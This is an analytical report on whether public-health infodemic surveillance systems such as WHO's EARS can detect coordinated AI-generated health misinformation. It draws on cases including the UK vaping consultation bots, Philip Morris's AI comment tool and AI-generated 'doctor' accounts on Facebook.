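# Can infodemic surveillance detect coordinated AI-generated health misinformation?

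## What infodemic surveillance is and what it is asked to detect

Infodemic surveillance is the continuous collection and analysis of public information, mostly online, to guide the response to a health emergency. An infodemic is the excess of information, true and false, that comes with such an emergency. Health agencies built these surveillance systems during the COVID-19 pandemic to track people's questions and fears and the false claims they were spreading. Since then, large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and can write, reword and translate posts, have come into general use. One person with an LLM and a few hundred accounts can post the same false claim about a vaccine in thousands of different wordings. Whether the pandemic-era systems could detect such a campaign depends partly on what their builders designed them to find.

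### From "infodemic" to infodemic surveillance

The word "infodemic" dates from the SARS outbreak of 2003. *When the Buzz Bites Back* (Rothkopf, 2003), a Washington Post article, described two epidemics, the virus itself and an "information epidemic" that had turned a regional health crisis into a worldwide economic one. One of its examples was Guangdong, the Chinese province where the outbreak probably began. Officials there refused to acknowledge the disease, rumours spread by text message, and people rushed to buy disinfectants. White vinegar that normally cost 50 cents a bottle sold for as much as $18. Rothkopf, who headed Intellibridge, a company that gathered intelligence from open sources, mentioned demagogues and propaganda only in passing. He recommended watching the web and local media for the first signs of trouble, then publishing the facts fully and quickly.

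Gunther Eysenbach, a digital health researcher, had coined a related term, "infodemiology", a few months earlier. Mackey, Baur and Eysenbach (2022), in *Advancing Infodemiology in a Digital Intensive Era*, trace it to his 2002 proposal to measure health misinformation much as epidemiologists measure disease. Eysenbach (2009), in *Infodemiology and Infoveillance*, defined it more broadly as the science of the distribution and determinants of information in an electronic medium or a population, with the aim of informing public health. "Infoveillance" is the use of the same data for surveillance.

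Eysenbach divided the field into demand (what people search for) and supply (what people publish). On the demand side, Eysenbach had bought a Google advertisement tied to flu-related search terms, because advertisers could see search statistics that Google did not share with researchers. Searches in Canada tracked the number of flu cases the following week. On the supply side, Eysenbach wanted health agencies to notice a surge of vaccine misinformation in time to counter it, but admitted that no sound method yet existed for tracking such material automatically. One suggestion was to compare the studies a website cites with the reference list of a systematic review, as a rough measure of how one-sided the site is.

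Eysenbach modeled his basic measures on those of epidemiology. Information prevalence is the number of items on a topic in a pool of text, and information incidence is the number of new items per unit of time. Both are useful, but neither accounts for who posted the items, so ten thousand posts from one operator give the same incidence as ten thousand posts from ten thousand worried parents.

The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the term "infodemic" at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 2 February 2020, it warned in its *Novel Coronavirus(2019-nCoV) Situation Report* (2020) of a "massive 'infodemic'", an over-abundance of accurate and inaccurate information that made it hard for people to find reliable guidance. Its staff were working to identify and refute the most prevalent rumours that could harm health, such as false cures. Two weeks later, WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom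 Ghebreyesus, told security officials and diplomats that "we're fighting an infodemic" (*Munich Security Conference*, 2020).

WHO's staff chose rumours by how common and how harmful they were, and later guidance follows the same logic. WHO and UNICEF's manual *How to build an infodemic insights report in six steps* (2023) describes an infodemic as containing questions, concerns, information voids and circulating misinformation and disinformation. An information void is a topic on which many people seek information but little reliable information is available. Analysts using the manual work with narratives, the stories that tie separate pieces of information together, and rate the risk of each one by how far it spreads or how badly it affects a vulnerable group. This definition of risk does not include who started the narrative.

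### The systems and their purposes

Three kinds of system do most infodemic surveillance. WHO's Early AI-Supported Response with Social Listening platform (EARS) showed health staff each day how people were talking about COVID-19 online, sorted by topic. WHO's Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources system (EIOS) scans openly available sources for signs of public health threats, such as disease outbreaks. National social listening teams collect their population's questions, worries and rumours and advise the health ministry on what to tell people.

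"Social listening" is a marketing term for analysing social media to learn what customers think of a brand. In public health it means analysing public posts and other feedback, which can include call-centre records, surveys and community meetings, to learn what people ask, believe and fear. *Using Machine Learning Technology (Early Artificial Intelligence–Supported Response With Social Listening Platform)* (White, Gombert and colleagues, 2023) describes the development of EARS and its pilot in 30 countries, and notes a difference between the two uses. A company may want to identify individuals to target them with advertisements, but a health agency that identified individual users could violate their privacy, so the EARS analyses report aggregates. Privacy is a good reason to do this, but it also means that the platform's designers avoided the close examination of particular accounts that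 an investigator of covert campaigns needs.

EIOS has a wider reach, with 120 countries and 30 organisations and networks using it by the end of 2025, according to WHO's *Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources* page. Its users judge it by the health events it helps them find. Paolo Tizzani of the World Organisation for Animal Health credits information from EIOS with roughly 10 to 15% of all official reports of exceptional animal health events. Rumours serve as leads for this work, so a post about dead poultry is valuable if it is true, regardless of who wrote it.

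*Managing an infodemic in the global south* (Combrink, Mkungeka and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 91 reports that South Africa's national social listening group issued between 2021 and 2023. The reports drew on social media, news, WhatsApp monitoring and community feedback. The review extracted 964 instances of misinformation and sorted them into 12 themes, including vaccination, healthcare and the claim that vaccines contain an electronic chip. The reports also contained 573 recommended actions, which centred on community engagement, health education, communication strategy and the credibility of public figures. The group's job was to decide what a ministry should explain next. It was not asked to identify the operators behind the misinformation.

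WHO does expect mature national programmes to do some of this work. Its *16C Infodemic Management*, a benchmark for rating countries on a five-level scale, places social listening reports at level 2. Procedures, tools and partnerships to detect disinformation come in at level 4, along with defences against cyberattacks, and at level 5 the infodemic team analyses social networks. A country can therefore reach level 3 without any means of detecting a covert campaign.

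### Four properties in one phrase

"Coordinated AI-generated health misinformation" means that a health claim is false, an AI wrote the text, and several accounts act together. It usually also implies that the accounts hide who runs them. Each of these four properties can occur without the others, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

*Generative AI and health misinformation* (Nan, 2026) defines health misinformation as health claims that are inaccurate, misleading or unsupported by evidence. A man who tells his followers, under his own name and in his own words, that vinegar cures COVID-19 is spreading misinformation, even if he sincerely believes it. A checker can establish that his claim is false by comparing it with the medical evidence at the time, without knowing anything about the account. Nan points out that many health claims are partly true or lack context, which makes them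 harder to check. For example, a post might correctly state that most patients in a hospital had received the vaccine, but wrongly imply that the vaccine doesn't work. In a town where nearly everyone is vaccinated, most patients will be vaccinated even if the vaccine works well, so the checker also needs the vaccination rate.

Combrink and colleagues follow the common usage in which misinformation is false information that people share without meaning to deceive, while disinformation is meant to deceive. The wording of a post rarely shows which it is, because a campaign of true believers and a campaign of people paid to lie can publish identical text.

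A post written with AI can be accurate. A nurse might correctly describe a vaccine's ordinary side effects in her second language, then ask a chatbot to polish the grammar, so that some of the sentences are the model's. Evidence of AI authorship comes either from statistical traces in the wording or from the records of the company whose model produced it. A tool that flags the nurse's post may be right about the AI without having found anything that should worry a health agency. Nan describes how LLMs produce confident falsehoods without anyone intending it, so a user who copies a chatbot's wrong answer into a forum creates a post with two of the properties, falsehood and AI authorship, but no campaign behind it.

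Coordination is often open. Members of a patient association who want their government to pay for a drug might all post the same letter on the same morning, under their real names and with the association's logo. A health ministry that asks every clinic to post the same vaccination reminder is also coordinating accounts. A single post cannot establish coordination, so an analyst has to compare accounts over time for shared wording, links or posting times, and then rule out the possibility that many people were reacting quickly to the same news story. Even a firm finding of coordination does not show whether the accounts belong to an open group, such as the patient association, or a covert operator.

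That separation depends on the last property. Suppose an employee of a vaccine manufacturer opens one account, poses as a retired nurse and posts the correct vaccination schedule, typed by hand. The posts are true, but the account is inauthentic, meaning that it misrepresents who runs it. A pseudonym alone does not make an account inauthentic. A hospital doctor who writes about staff shortages under a pen name withholds a name without pretending to be someone else. Readers may be unable to tell these two cases apart. The useful evidence is registration details, login addresses and payments, most of which the platform holds, or a leak or confession.

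A health agency can do much of its work without knowing who is behind a claim. If a false cure is spreading, people need a correction whether the claim came from a frightened neighbour or a paid operator. The source matters when the agency treats posts as a sign of public opinion. A ministry that mistakes one person's thousand accounts for a thousand anxious citizens may redesign its vaccination messages around a fear that few people have, and its reply may spread the claim to people who had never seen it.

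### How to score a detection method

Judging any of these methods requires a few standard measures, which are easiest to understand through an example with invented counts. Suppose an analyst examines 1,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to a campaign, and a method flags 170 of the 1,000.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign accounts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Innocent accounts | 90 | 810 | 900 |
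| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of real cases that the method finds (80 of 100, or 80%). Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real (80 of 170, or about 47%). The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the method flags (90 of 900, or 10%). Specificity is one minus that rate (90%). The base rate is the share of all examined cases that are real (100 of 1,000, or 10%).

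People often confuse precision, the share of flagged accounts that are flagged correctly, with the false positive rate, the share of innocent accounts that are flagged. In the example, the method flags only one in ten innocent accounts, yet more than half of the accounts it flags are innocent.

Many detection methods give each case a score instead of a yes or no, and the user picks a threshold above which to raise a flag. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. The AUC (area under the curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the method scores a random real case above a random innocent one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two campaign accounts score 0.9 and 0.4, and three innocent accounts score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The campaign account scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one campaign account and one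 innocent account, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A health agency cannot work out from the AUC alone how many false alarms to expect at its chosen threshold, because the AUC measures only how well the method ranks cases.

All of these measures depend on what the testers count as a real case. When White and colleagues measured precision and recall for EARS, a real case was a post that belonged to a given topic, which reviewers could label by reading the post. The text of a post does not show whether it belongs to a campaign, so a test of coordination detection needs labels from another source, such as a platform's own investigation.

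Recall also depends on whether the unit counted is the account or the campaign. A method that flags five of a campaign's hundred accounts has a recall of 5% on accounts, but it has found the campaign if those five lead an investigator to the operator.

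## AI-assisted health campaigns on record and the traces they left

Covert health campaigns are older than LLMs. The US military ran one against a Chinese vaccine during the pandemic, and tobacco companies organised mass responses to government consultations well before chatbots existed. LLMs make part of this work much cheaper, but investigators have often caught campaigns through the parts that LLMs do little to help with.

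### What an LLM changes for the operator

A person typing 40 words a minute would need 3,750 hours, or about two years of full-time work, to write a government 90,000 comments of 100 words each, all worded differently. An LLM would produce the same nine million words as roughly 12 million tokens (the word fragments by which AI companies charge for text), which would cost $12 at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens.

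The $12 pays for variety among the comments. Pasting one comment 90,000 times would have been free, but a clerk could sort the comments in a spreadsheet, see that they were identical and count them as one. Varying the wording gives the operator some protection from this simple check.

LLMs also make language less of an obstacle. An operator who speaks only English can publish in Dutch and Portuguese without hiring anyone or producing the clumsy phrasing that used to make readers suspicious. Fake personas are easier to maintain too. An operator who poses as a retired nurse for six months has to keep details such as her number of grandchildren consistent. With an LLM, the operator can put her biography and earlier posts into each prompt, have the model answer strangers in her voice, and do the same for three hundred other characters.

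*Generative AI and health misinformation: production, propagation, and mitigation* (Saeidnia, Jahani and colleagues, 2026) reviews 15 empirical studies published between January 2023 and August 2025 and concludes that generative AI substantially raises the volume, speed and apparent credibility of health disinformation. Readers often struggled to tell AI-written falsehoods from human-written ones, and their willingness to share a claim depended only loosely on how accurate they thought it was. Fifteen studies is a small evidence base, and findings about what the tools make possible do not show how many operators use them.

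Each post still has to come through an account, a web form or an email address, over an internet connection that the receiving company or ministry can log. A new account has no followers, and buying an audience leaves a payment record. AI agents that can operate a web browser now do some of this work, but they also need accounts and connections.

An operator can vary the wording of posts more freely than their message. A supplement seller has to give readers a way to buy the supplement, and a campaign against a vape ban has to keep opposing it. An analyst who compares enough posts can look for this shared purpose, but it is weak evidence by itself because sincere opponents of the ban have the same purpose.

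### The UK vaping consultation

In autumn 2023 the UK's Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) asked the public about its plan for a "smokefree generation", under which shops could never legally sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009. It also asked about vapes, including whether to restrict the sale of disposable ones. The form had 71 questions, according to *The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)*, a study of the arguments that tobacco and nicotine companies made against the policy. Respondents could also write up to 300 words in each of 27 optional comment boxes.

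*Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports that the UK's Department of Health and Social Care received 118,756 responses in eight weeks and discarded 90,835 of them (76%) as bot submissions. The data in these responses did not fit the "survey flow" of people who completed the form by hand. Many responses were also duplicates, and they arrived at high frequency from a small number of IP addresses.

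DHSC has not disclosed which mismatches with the survey flow it looked for, but one could arise when a program bypasses the form's pages and sends a finished set of answers straight to the server. An online form leads a person through its pages in order, and some pages may appear only after a particular answer. The program's set may lack a required answer, or include an answer to a question that a person filling in the form would never have reached.

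Almost three years later, Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath examined the discarded responses for a short report in *Tobacco Control*. They needed three Freedom of Information requests to get the data from DHSC. DHSC refused the first request, for all responses, because of the cost. It refused a narrower one because it considered metadata (the technical record of each submission) and demographic data exempt. When they asked only for the content of the responses, it sent a summary table and a data file.

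Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), a news site's account of the study, reports that all 90,835 flagged responses consisted of multiple-choice selections with no written comment. All but two answered only three questions. More than 99.9% opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, and the same number gave social media as how the respondent had heard about the consultation.

If DHSC had counted the bot responses, the headline result would have changed from majority support for restrictions on disposable vapes to majority opposition. Of the 27,921 responses it kept, 79.6% supported restrictions and about 5,700 did not. Adding some 90,800 bot responses brings the opposition to about 96,500 out of 118,756, or the 81.3% that Maani and Gilmore calculated.

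Newspapers and websites reported this in October 2026 as an attack by "AI bots", but the evidence does not show that AI was used. Bowthorpe (2026), in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation 'generated by AI bots'*, told readers of Doctors.net.uk that artificial intelligence bots had created the responses. The responses contain no text that an LLM could have written, and a short script can tick three boxes 90,000 times. Maani and Gilmore do not name the technology, and the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026), which announced their findings, uses only the terms "bot-generated" and "automated". Somebody may have asked a chatbot to write the script, but there is no published evidence for or against this.

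Outsiders also cannot rule out that real people were behind some of the responses. DHSC called them "unambiguously" automated and may well be right, but it withheld the records that contain the evidence on internet addresses. A vape shop, for example, could put a button on its website saying "Tell the government to leave vapes alone", and each press could make the shop's server submit a form with the same three answers already filled in. DHSC would then receive duplicates from a single address, with data that did not fit the survey flow, and all of them might name social media because the shop advertised there. There is no sign that this happened. The submission logs could probably settle it, since customers would press the button mostly during waking hours, while a script can run all night at a steady rate.

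The senders of the responses are unknown. Maani and Gilmore wrote that they could not attribute "source, intent or commercial sponsorship", but they thought the scale and one-sidedness pointed to a coordinated campaign, and they noted the tobacco industry's record. In the UK's earlier consultation on plain cigarette packaging, 665,989 of 668,433 responses were campaign responses. DHSC required every respondent to declare any links to the tobacco industry, and 307 did so, but it did not ask directly about links to the vaping industry. Maani and Gilmore want future consultations to ask more explicit questions about conflicts of interest. Such questions would help identify lobbyists who answer honestly, but not bots that give false answers.

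The case therefore provides good evidence of coordination and fairly good evidence of fake respondents, but no evidence of AI authorship, and opposing a ban is an opinion rather than a false health claim. Still, it suggests how an AI-written version might have gone. DHSC sorted individuals' written comments with a topic model, a program that groups texts by the words they share, and at least two officials then named the themes. If an LLM had filled the comment boxes with 90,000 varied complaints about personal freedom, the topic model could have grouped them into a large theme that readers of the sample quotations would have had little reason to doubt. But the responses would still have come at high frequency from a few addresses, so DHSC could have discarded them before anyone read them.

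### Philip Morris and the EU consultation

AI-written responses turned up in 2026 when the European Commission asked for public comments on revising its rules for tobacco products and tobacco advertising. The consultation drew more than 80,000 responses in a month, while 97% of similar consultations draw fewer than 1,000.

Journalists from the Dutch broadcaster NOS and the investigative programme Pointer analysed more than 65,000 of the responses, from 15 countries, using the AI-text detector Pangram and other statistical models. They judged 35% highly likely to be entirely AI-generated, according to NL Times' *Most Dutch EU tobacco rule submissions were generated by a tobacco company's AI tool* (2026). In the Netherlands, the share was 71% of 786 responses.

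The journalists attributed most of the Dutch AI responses to "Your Voice Your Choice", a tool from the tobacco company Philip Morris International. Posters in tobacco shops and the website of IQOS, the company's heated tobacco brand, carried a QR code for it. Users answered questions about whether they smoked, what they used and what they cared about, and the tool turned the answers into a first-person comment to send to the Commission. Eleven of the twelve "important aspects" users could choose led to arguments against stricter rules. The company's name appeared only in small print, according to Génération Sans Tabac's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026), published by a French anti-smoking organisation.

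Philip Morris rejects the accusation of manipulation. *Philip Morris rejects press claims it 'rigged' the EU tobacco consultation* (Torbidoni, 2026) quotes the company's claim that users "retained full control over their contributions at all times" and could edit the text. The company also accused anti-tobacco lobbyists of trying to discredit thousands of citizens. DutchNews' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules* reports the company's claim that it used standard AI settings to make the texts readable and did not steer anyone.

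Part of this defence holds up. The people who sent the comments were apparently real, and many smokers do oppose tighter rules. Only six of the 370 Dutch responses that the journalists tied to the tool with high confidence supported tighter regulation, but a company that recruits in tobacco shops should expect lopsided results even with a neutral tool. The tool's contents are harder to defend, because when the journalists ran it automatically, it often added arguments that the user had not selected, such as the claim that stricter rules could backfire. Génération Sans Tabac counts at least 50 such cases. Someone who ticked "flavours" and skimmed the result may have sent the Commission an argument they had never considered.

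In August 2026, after doctors complained about the campaign, the Dutch Advertising Code Committee also found that the tool strongly steered its users and ruled that the campaign broke the Dutch ban on tobacco advertising. TabakNee's *Your Choice Campaign PMI is Prohibited Advertising* (2026), which reports the ruling, comes from the Youth Smoking Prevention Foundation, which backed the complaint. The committee considered whether the posters, flyers and website counted as advertising, and did not rule on whether the comments genuinely expressed their senders' views.

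The number of comments that came from the tool is less certain. DutchNews reports more than 700 for the Netherlands, but 71% of 786 is about 560. Some users may have rewritten their text enough to get past the detector, or the higher figure may count something slightly different. The safest figure is the 370 high-confidence cases. Across the 15 countries, the 35% (about 22,500 responses) also includes people who asked an ordinary chatbot to write up their own opinion, as Génération Sans Tabac acknowledges, so these responses can't all be attributed to Philip Morris.

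Other companies may have done the same. In a Dutch parliamentary motion, *Motie van het lid Synhaeve c.s.*, the politician Synhaeve (2026) asserts that British American Tobacco uses a similar AI tool. The motion does not include an analysis like the one the journalists did for Philip Morris.

This case has the best evidence of LLM-written text in a coordinated health campaign. Two of the four properties are well established, because AI wrote the comments and a company organised them. Falsehood is much less clear. The tool's claim that alternative nicotine products are less harmful than cigarettes is partly true but needs context, because it leaves out teenagers who would otherwise use neither. The senders did not misrepresent who they were, so their accounts do not count as inauthentic, although the comments were misleading about who had written them. The Commission's task is therefore less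 straightforward than DHSC's was. It can't reject the responses as fraud, and it told the press that it would take AI campaigns into account when weighing them.

The journalists could also use the tool themselves and compare samples of its output with the public's comments. An investigator looking at anonymous vaccine posts from a covert operator would have no such samples and might not know that a tool exists.

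Without this additional evidence, the 80,000 responses would prove little. The number of responses was also inconclusive in a separate EU consultation on tobacco taxes. The organisation Impact Unfiltered reported fraudulent contributions to that consultation, and Génération Sans Tabac relayed the findings. An opinion piece in The Critic replied that 18,480 responses is a modest number for taxes that affect tens of millions of people, and that an EU consultation on daylight saving time drew 4.6 million in 2018 without any conspiracy. The comparison is fair because many people respond when a rule affects their daily lives, but it does not show who sent the 18,480 responses.

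### AI doctors on Facebook

The Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es investigated false medical claims in *From Doctors to Healers* (2026). It identified 232 Facebook profiles and pages in English and Spanish that give supposed health advice and together have more than 81.5 million followers. Of these accounts, 36.2% publish videos of AI-generated characters posing as doctors. Other characters pose as grandparents or healers.

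Maldita.es examined 29 Spanish-language accounts whose avatars appeared to be doctors. All had published misinformation about illnesses, and 41% had done so about cancer. One, "Dr Alejandro Gómez", claimed in a video that four fruits starve cancer cells. Others promoted coffee, turmeric or soursop against cancer, or claimed that the mRNA in COVID-19 vaccines causes "turbo cancers", which is not a recognized medical term.

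The accounts left several kinds of public evidence. Some used mismatched names, such as a "Dra Barbara" whose profile picture carried the name "Dr K. Smith". Google's Gemini chatbot found SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google adds to the output of its AI tools, in the fruit video. The watermark shows that someone used those tools to make the video, but the script could be the work of an LLM or of a person copying an old chain email.

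Most of this activity is motivated by money. The accounts send their followers to websites that sell supplements, guides and books. Maldita.es found one English-language and one Spanish-language account that both sent people to the same €29.59 supplement on Amazon. This connection is worth investigating, but it doesn't prove that one person runs both accounts, since unrelated marketers can earn commission on the same product. Two of the "doctors" also posted the same coffee claim, but that doesn't prove a shared operator either, since competing sellers copy whatever sells. There is good evidence of false claims, AI-made video and fake identities, but the 232 accounts could belong to one operator or two hundred.

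The total follower count, which averages about 350,000 per account, can also overstate reach. Someone who follows ten of the accounts is counted ten times, and followers may not see the posts. The fruit video had just over 19,000 views. The comments may be a better guide to influence. The video invited viewers to comment "NATURAL" to receive an ebook, and many did, including one who thanked the "doctor" for the advice.

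Those comments could mislead an analyst who searches for identical text to find coordination. Hundreds of accounts posting the same word under the same video look like a bot network, but many may belong to people who are worried about cancer and want a free book. The operator's own posts, meanwhile, can vary from one "doctor" to the next.

### How the campaigns came to light

Fact-checkers find many AI-made health falsehoods without finding a campaign behind them. *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster, examined 112 AI-made or AI-altered items that circulated between January 2025 and March 2026. The researchers judged 94 of them substantively false or misleading, and 46 capable of contributing to real harm. Health was one of eight areas of risk. They chose the items as a range of examples and included false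 statements by chatbots, so the numbers can't be used to estimate how common such material is.

The operators in the other cases made things fairly easy for investigators. Whoever targeted the UK consultation sent tens of thousands of near-empty forms through a few connections. Philip Morris advertised its tool on posters. The Facebook accounts have to be conspicuous to attract buyers. An operator who only wanted to make parents nervous about a vaccine would not need to sell or advertise anything, and could spread differently worded posts over many accounts and connections at a human pace, leaving outsiders far less evidence. The known cases are therefore better evidence of which campaigns are easy to find than of how many exist. Social media platforms and AI companies are better placed to find the quieter ones because they hold the account records that these investigators lacked.

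The table lists the three main cases and the traces they left. An infodemic surveillance team reading public posts could normally see the text and links, and perhaps the timing.

| Trace | UK vaping consultation, 2023 | EU tobacco consultation, 2026 | Facebook health accounts, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and media | No written text; three ticked answers, often duplicated | High AI-detector scores; arguments typical of the company's tool | Recurring false cures; an AI watermark in a video |
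| Timing | Submissions at high frequency | More than 80,000 responses in a month | Not among the main findings |
| Links | None in the responses | QR codes leading to the tool | Links to shops, including one product that two accounts shared |
| Accounts | Respondents who were probably fake | Apparently real people sending text that a company's tool wrote | AI-generated "doctors", some with mismatched names |
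| Internet addresses | A small number, according to DHSC, which withheld the records | With the Commission | With Meta, Facebook's owner |
| Money | Sponsor unknown | Philip Morris ran the tool | Sales of supplements, guides and books |

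## Which posts surveillance systems collect and which records they drop

Between December 2020 and February 2022, WHO's EARS platform collected 215,469,045 public posts about COVID-19. A covert campaign could have written thousands of them. To find it, an analyst would have needed to know which accounts wrote the posts, exactly when, and who reshared them. The designers of EARS deliberately left out most of this information.

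### How a post got into EARS

Citibeats, a Barcelona data company, collected posts for WHO. White and colleagues report that it obtained them daily through data providers, using a separate list of COVID-19 search terms for each country and language. The 30-country pilot began in English, French, Portuguese and Spanish, and added Arabic, German, Indonesian, Italian and Thai in September 2021.

EARS collected only public posts that matched its search terms, included location data and were not retweets. It needed the location data because it reported results by country. A classifier then discarded about two-thirds of the posts as noise because they fitted none of its 41 topics, and sorted the rest. Analysts mostly saw counts, such as how many posts from Mexico in a given week concerned vaccines, how many of those asked a question, and how many came from men, women or organisations.

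Twitter supplied 93% of the posts in the country breakdown, which covers about 202 million of the total. Facebook supplied 0.66%, and the remaining 6% came from forums, blogs, news comments and other websites. White and colleagues say that social media monitoring tools rely heavily on Twitter because its data is available, so the mix of sources is a poor guide to where people talk. The United States, the United Kingdom and Brazil together supplied 62% of the posts. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, a country of roughly 100 million people, EARS collected 185,019 posts in 15 months, or about 400 a day. Only 800 of these came from Facebook, so EARS would almost certainly have missed a campaign on Congolese Facebook pages.

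WHO's earlier system was skewed in the same way. *Infodemic Signal Detection During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, by Purnat, Vacca and colleagues, describes a weekly analysis that began in March 2020 and used Meltwater, a commercial monitoring service, to search nine kinds of public source in English and French. Twitter supplied 87.02% of the data, blogs 5.34%, Reddit 4.34% and Facebook 0.03%. As with EARS, the main product was a count of posts and questions per topic, but the analysis also looked at influencers, the prominent accounts spreading information about COVID-19. An analyst can learn a little more about the accounts behind a topic this way, but it would not help much in detecting 400 fake accounts with 30 followers each.

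### Why EARS left records out, and what that costs

White and colleagues excluded retweets to give every opinion equal weight and limit the effect of viral events. This makes sense for a health ministry. If 50,000 fans retweet a footballer's joke about vaccines, a count that includes retweets will obscure the 900 parents who asked that week where to get a second dose.

The privacy rules are also reasonable, because a post about COVID-19 can reveal that its author is pregnant or has a weak immune system. EARS's users also include governments, some of which might want to identify people who criticise their lockdowns. White and colleagues list preventing mass surveillance among the ethical conditions for using AI in this work.

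Before LLMs, the retweet rule also gave some protection against manipulation. If an operator made 400 fake accounts retweet one post, EARS would count one post. With an LLM, each of the 400 accounts can publish its own version, and EARS would count all 400.

The gender filter has a similar weakness. EARS inferred an author's gender partly from the account's name and biography, so that analysts could pick out posts by women, who are underrepresented in online data. An operator can have an LLM write 400 biographies of worried mothers as easily as 400 posts.

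The gender filter also shows that the software had access to account details before analysts received their anonymised results. A future system could replace each account name with a code that stays the same from post to post, and keep the exact time of posting, so that analysts could compare the behaviour of accounts without seeing who owns them. This would protect privacy only partly, since anyone with the text of a public post can often find its author with a search engine. White and colleagues call network analysis a promising way to find accounts that amplify misinformation, but leave it to future work because of this conflict with privacy. WHO staff and selected partners had a private dashboard with more detailed, anonymised data, so they may have been able to see somewhat more than the public counts.

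The table shows what an investigator of a covert campaign would miss in the EARS results.

| Record | Why EARS analysts lack it | Detection method that loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Account names and histories | Privacy; the results describe populations | Comparing accounts over weeks or months for similar behaviour |
| Retweets | A few viral voices would dominate the counts | Finding groups of accounts that keep resharing the same posts |
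| Exact posting times | The dashboards show daily and weekly changes | Finding accounts that post within seconds of each other, or at a steady rate all night |
| Posts without location data | EARS reports by country | Tracing a network when some of its accounts show no location |
| Posts that fit no topic, including bare hashtags | The classifier treats them as noise | Finding accounts that push the same hashtag together |
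| Images and video | The classifier works on text | Matching reused pictures; checking for AI watermarks |

Coordination analysis compares accounts in pairs, so excluding accounts that show no location removes a larger share of the possible links than of the accounts. A campaign of 100 accounts contains 4,950 pairs. If half of the accounts show no location, the remaining 50 form only 1,225 pairs, a loss of about three-quarters. The campaign's operator can also choose to leave locations off.

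Surveillance systems keep the text of posts and a daily count by topic and country, which can still show that a subject is growing unusually fast.

### Buying data from X

A health agency building a fuller system today would find the data harder to get. In July 2026, X, formerly Twitter, charged developers $0.005 for each post they read and $0.010 for each user profile. At the per-post price, reading the 188.6 million Twitter posts in the EARS country breakdown would cost about $943,000.

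An agency could not buy that many posts through X's pay-per-use plan, which caps customers at 3 million posts a month, because EARS averaged about 12.6 million. Anyone who needs more has to negotiate an Enterprise contract, which X prices individually for each customer. Duong (2026), in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*, notes that X intends pay-per-use for hobbyists, prototypes and applications with a limited number of users, and that commercial users still need the Enterprise plan. A contractor like Citibeats would probably count as a commercial user.

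Small investigations, however, are now fairly cheap. A ministry that suspects a campaign behind one vaccine rumour could buy 200,000 posts for $1,000 and the profiles of 50,000 authors for another $500. Under the flat-rate system that X replaced in 2026, it would have had to choose between a $200 plan and a $5,000 plan, both with tight limits. The new prices suit an agency that already has a suspicion to follow up, but they don't help much with the continuous monitoring that might have raised it.

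### CrowdTangle and the Digital Services Act

Facebook has become harder to study as well. In August 2024 its owner, Meta, closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to track public posts on Facebook and Instagram, despite their pleas to keep it. Meta's replacement, the Meta Content Library, was open to academic and non-profit researchers who applied for access. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, write that researchers can no longer measure how many people see AI-generated health claims because platforms have withdrawn the necessary access. They think this is partly because developers train AI models on users' posts, which makes the posts valuable and gives platforms a reason to stop sharing them freely.

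The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the main legal way to regain some of this access. Its strictest rules apply to very large platforms and search engines, which Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, defines as those that 10% of the EU population visit each month. These companies must let qualifying researchers use their public data. Vetted researchers can also request non-public data to study "systemic risks", which under the Act include harm to public health. In August 2026 the European Commission added Reddit, a source for both WHO systems, to the platforms subject to these rules.

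DeVerna and colleagues say that compliance has fallen well short of the law. The Commission, for example, fined X €120 million for breaching the DSA's transparency rules. According to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*, the US government has said it will join Elon Musk's attempt to overturn the fine. Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for meeting its duties on transparency and researcher access and gave the company six months to carry it out, so the deadline is about mid-January 2027.

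Even if every platform complied, the DSA would not replace a surveillance feed. The access is for research projects, so a health ministry would probably need a university as a partner. Approval also takes months, which makes it of little use in the first week of an outbreak. And because the Act concerns risks in the EU, it gives a ministry in Nigeria no comparable right to data about Nigerian posts.

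### Closed groups

No public data feed covers private messages, where dangerous rumours can spread. In 2025, a rumour in the DRC's Tshopo province claimed that a handshake with a stranger could make a man's genitals disappear. According to the Africa Infodemic Response Alliance's *Infodemic Insights Report* (2025), it began in local WhatsApp groups and on Facebook pages, and videos from churches seemed to show victims being healed. In the village of Ilambi, attackers lynched four health workers who were there on assignment. There is no sign that anyone coordinated the rumour or wrote it with AI, but a coordinated campaign using AI could spread the same way.

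The alliance, a network that WHO hosts, learns about messages like these from people. Its field liaisons pass on WhatsApp messages they receive, and more than 350 infodemic managers, communication specialists and fact-checkers share what they come across. It also monitors what circulates offline in the DRC, Kenya and Nigeria. Of the 22,103 social media interactions it tracked in the first half of October 2025, 86% were on Facebook and 8% on X. EARS counts posts rather than interactions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a system like EARS, which gets 93% of its material from Twitter, would miss most of the online discussion in the region. The alliance's software also can't identify where activity on X comes from, so its analysts could not apply the EARS location rule to X.

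An analyst who receives a forwarded message can read the text but usually cannot see who first sent it or how many groups received it. If an operator used an LLM to write a different version for every group, five liaisons might pass on five different messages. An experienced analyst could recognise the shared claim but could not tell whether the messages came from one operator or from five villages repeating a story in their own words. Unlike software, the liaisons can ask the person who forwarded the message where it came from.

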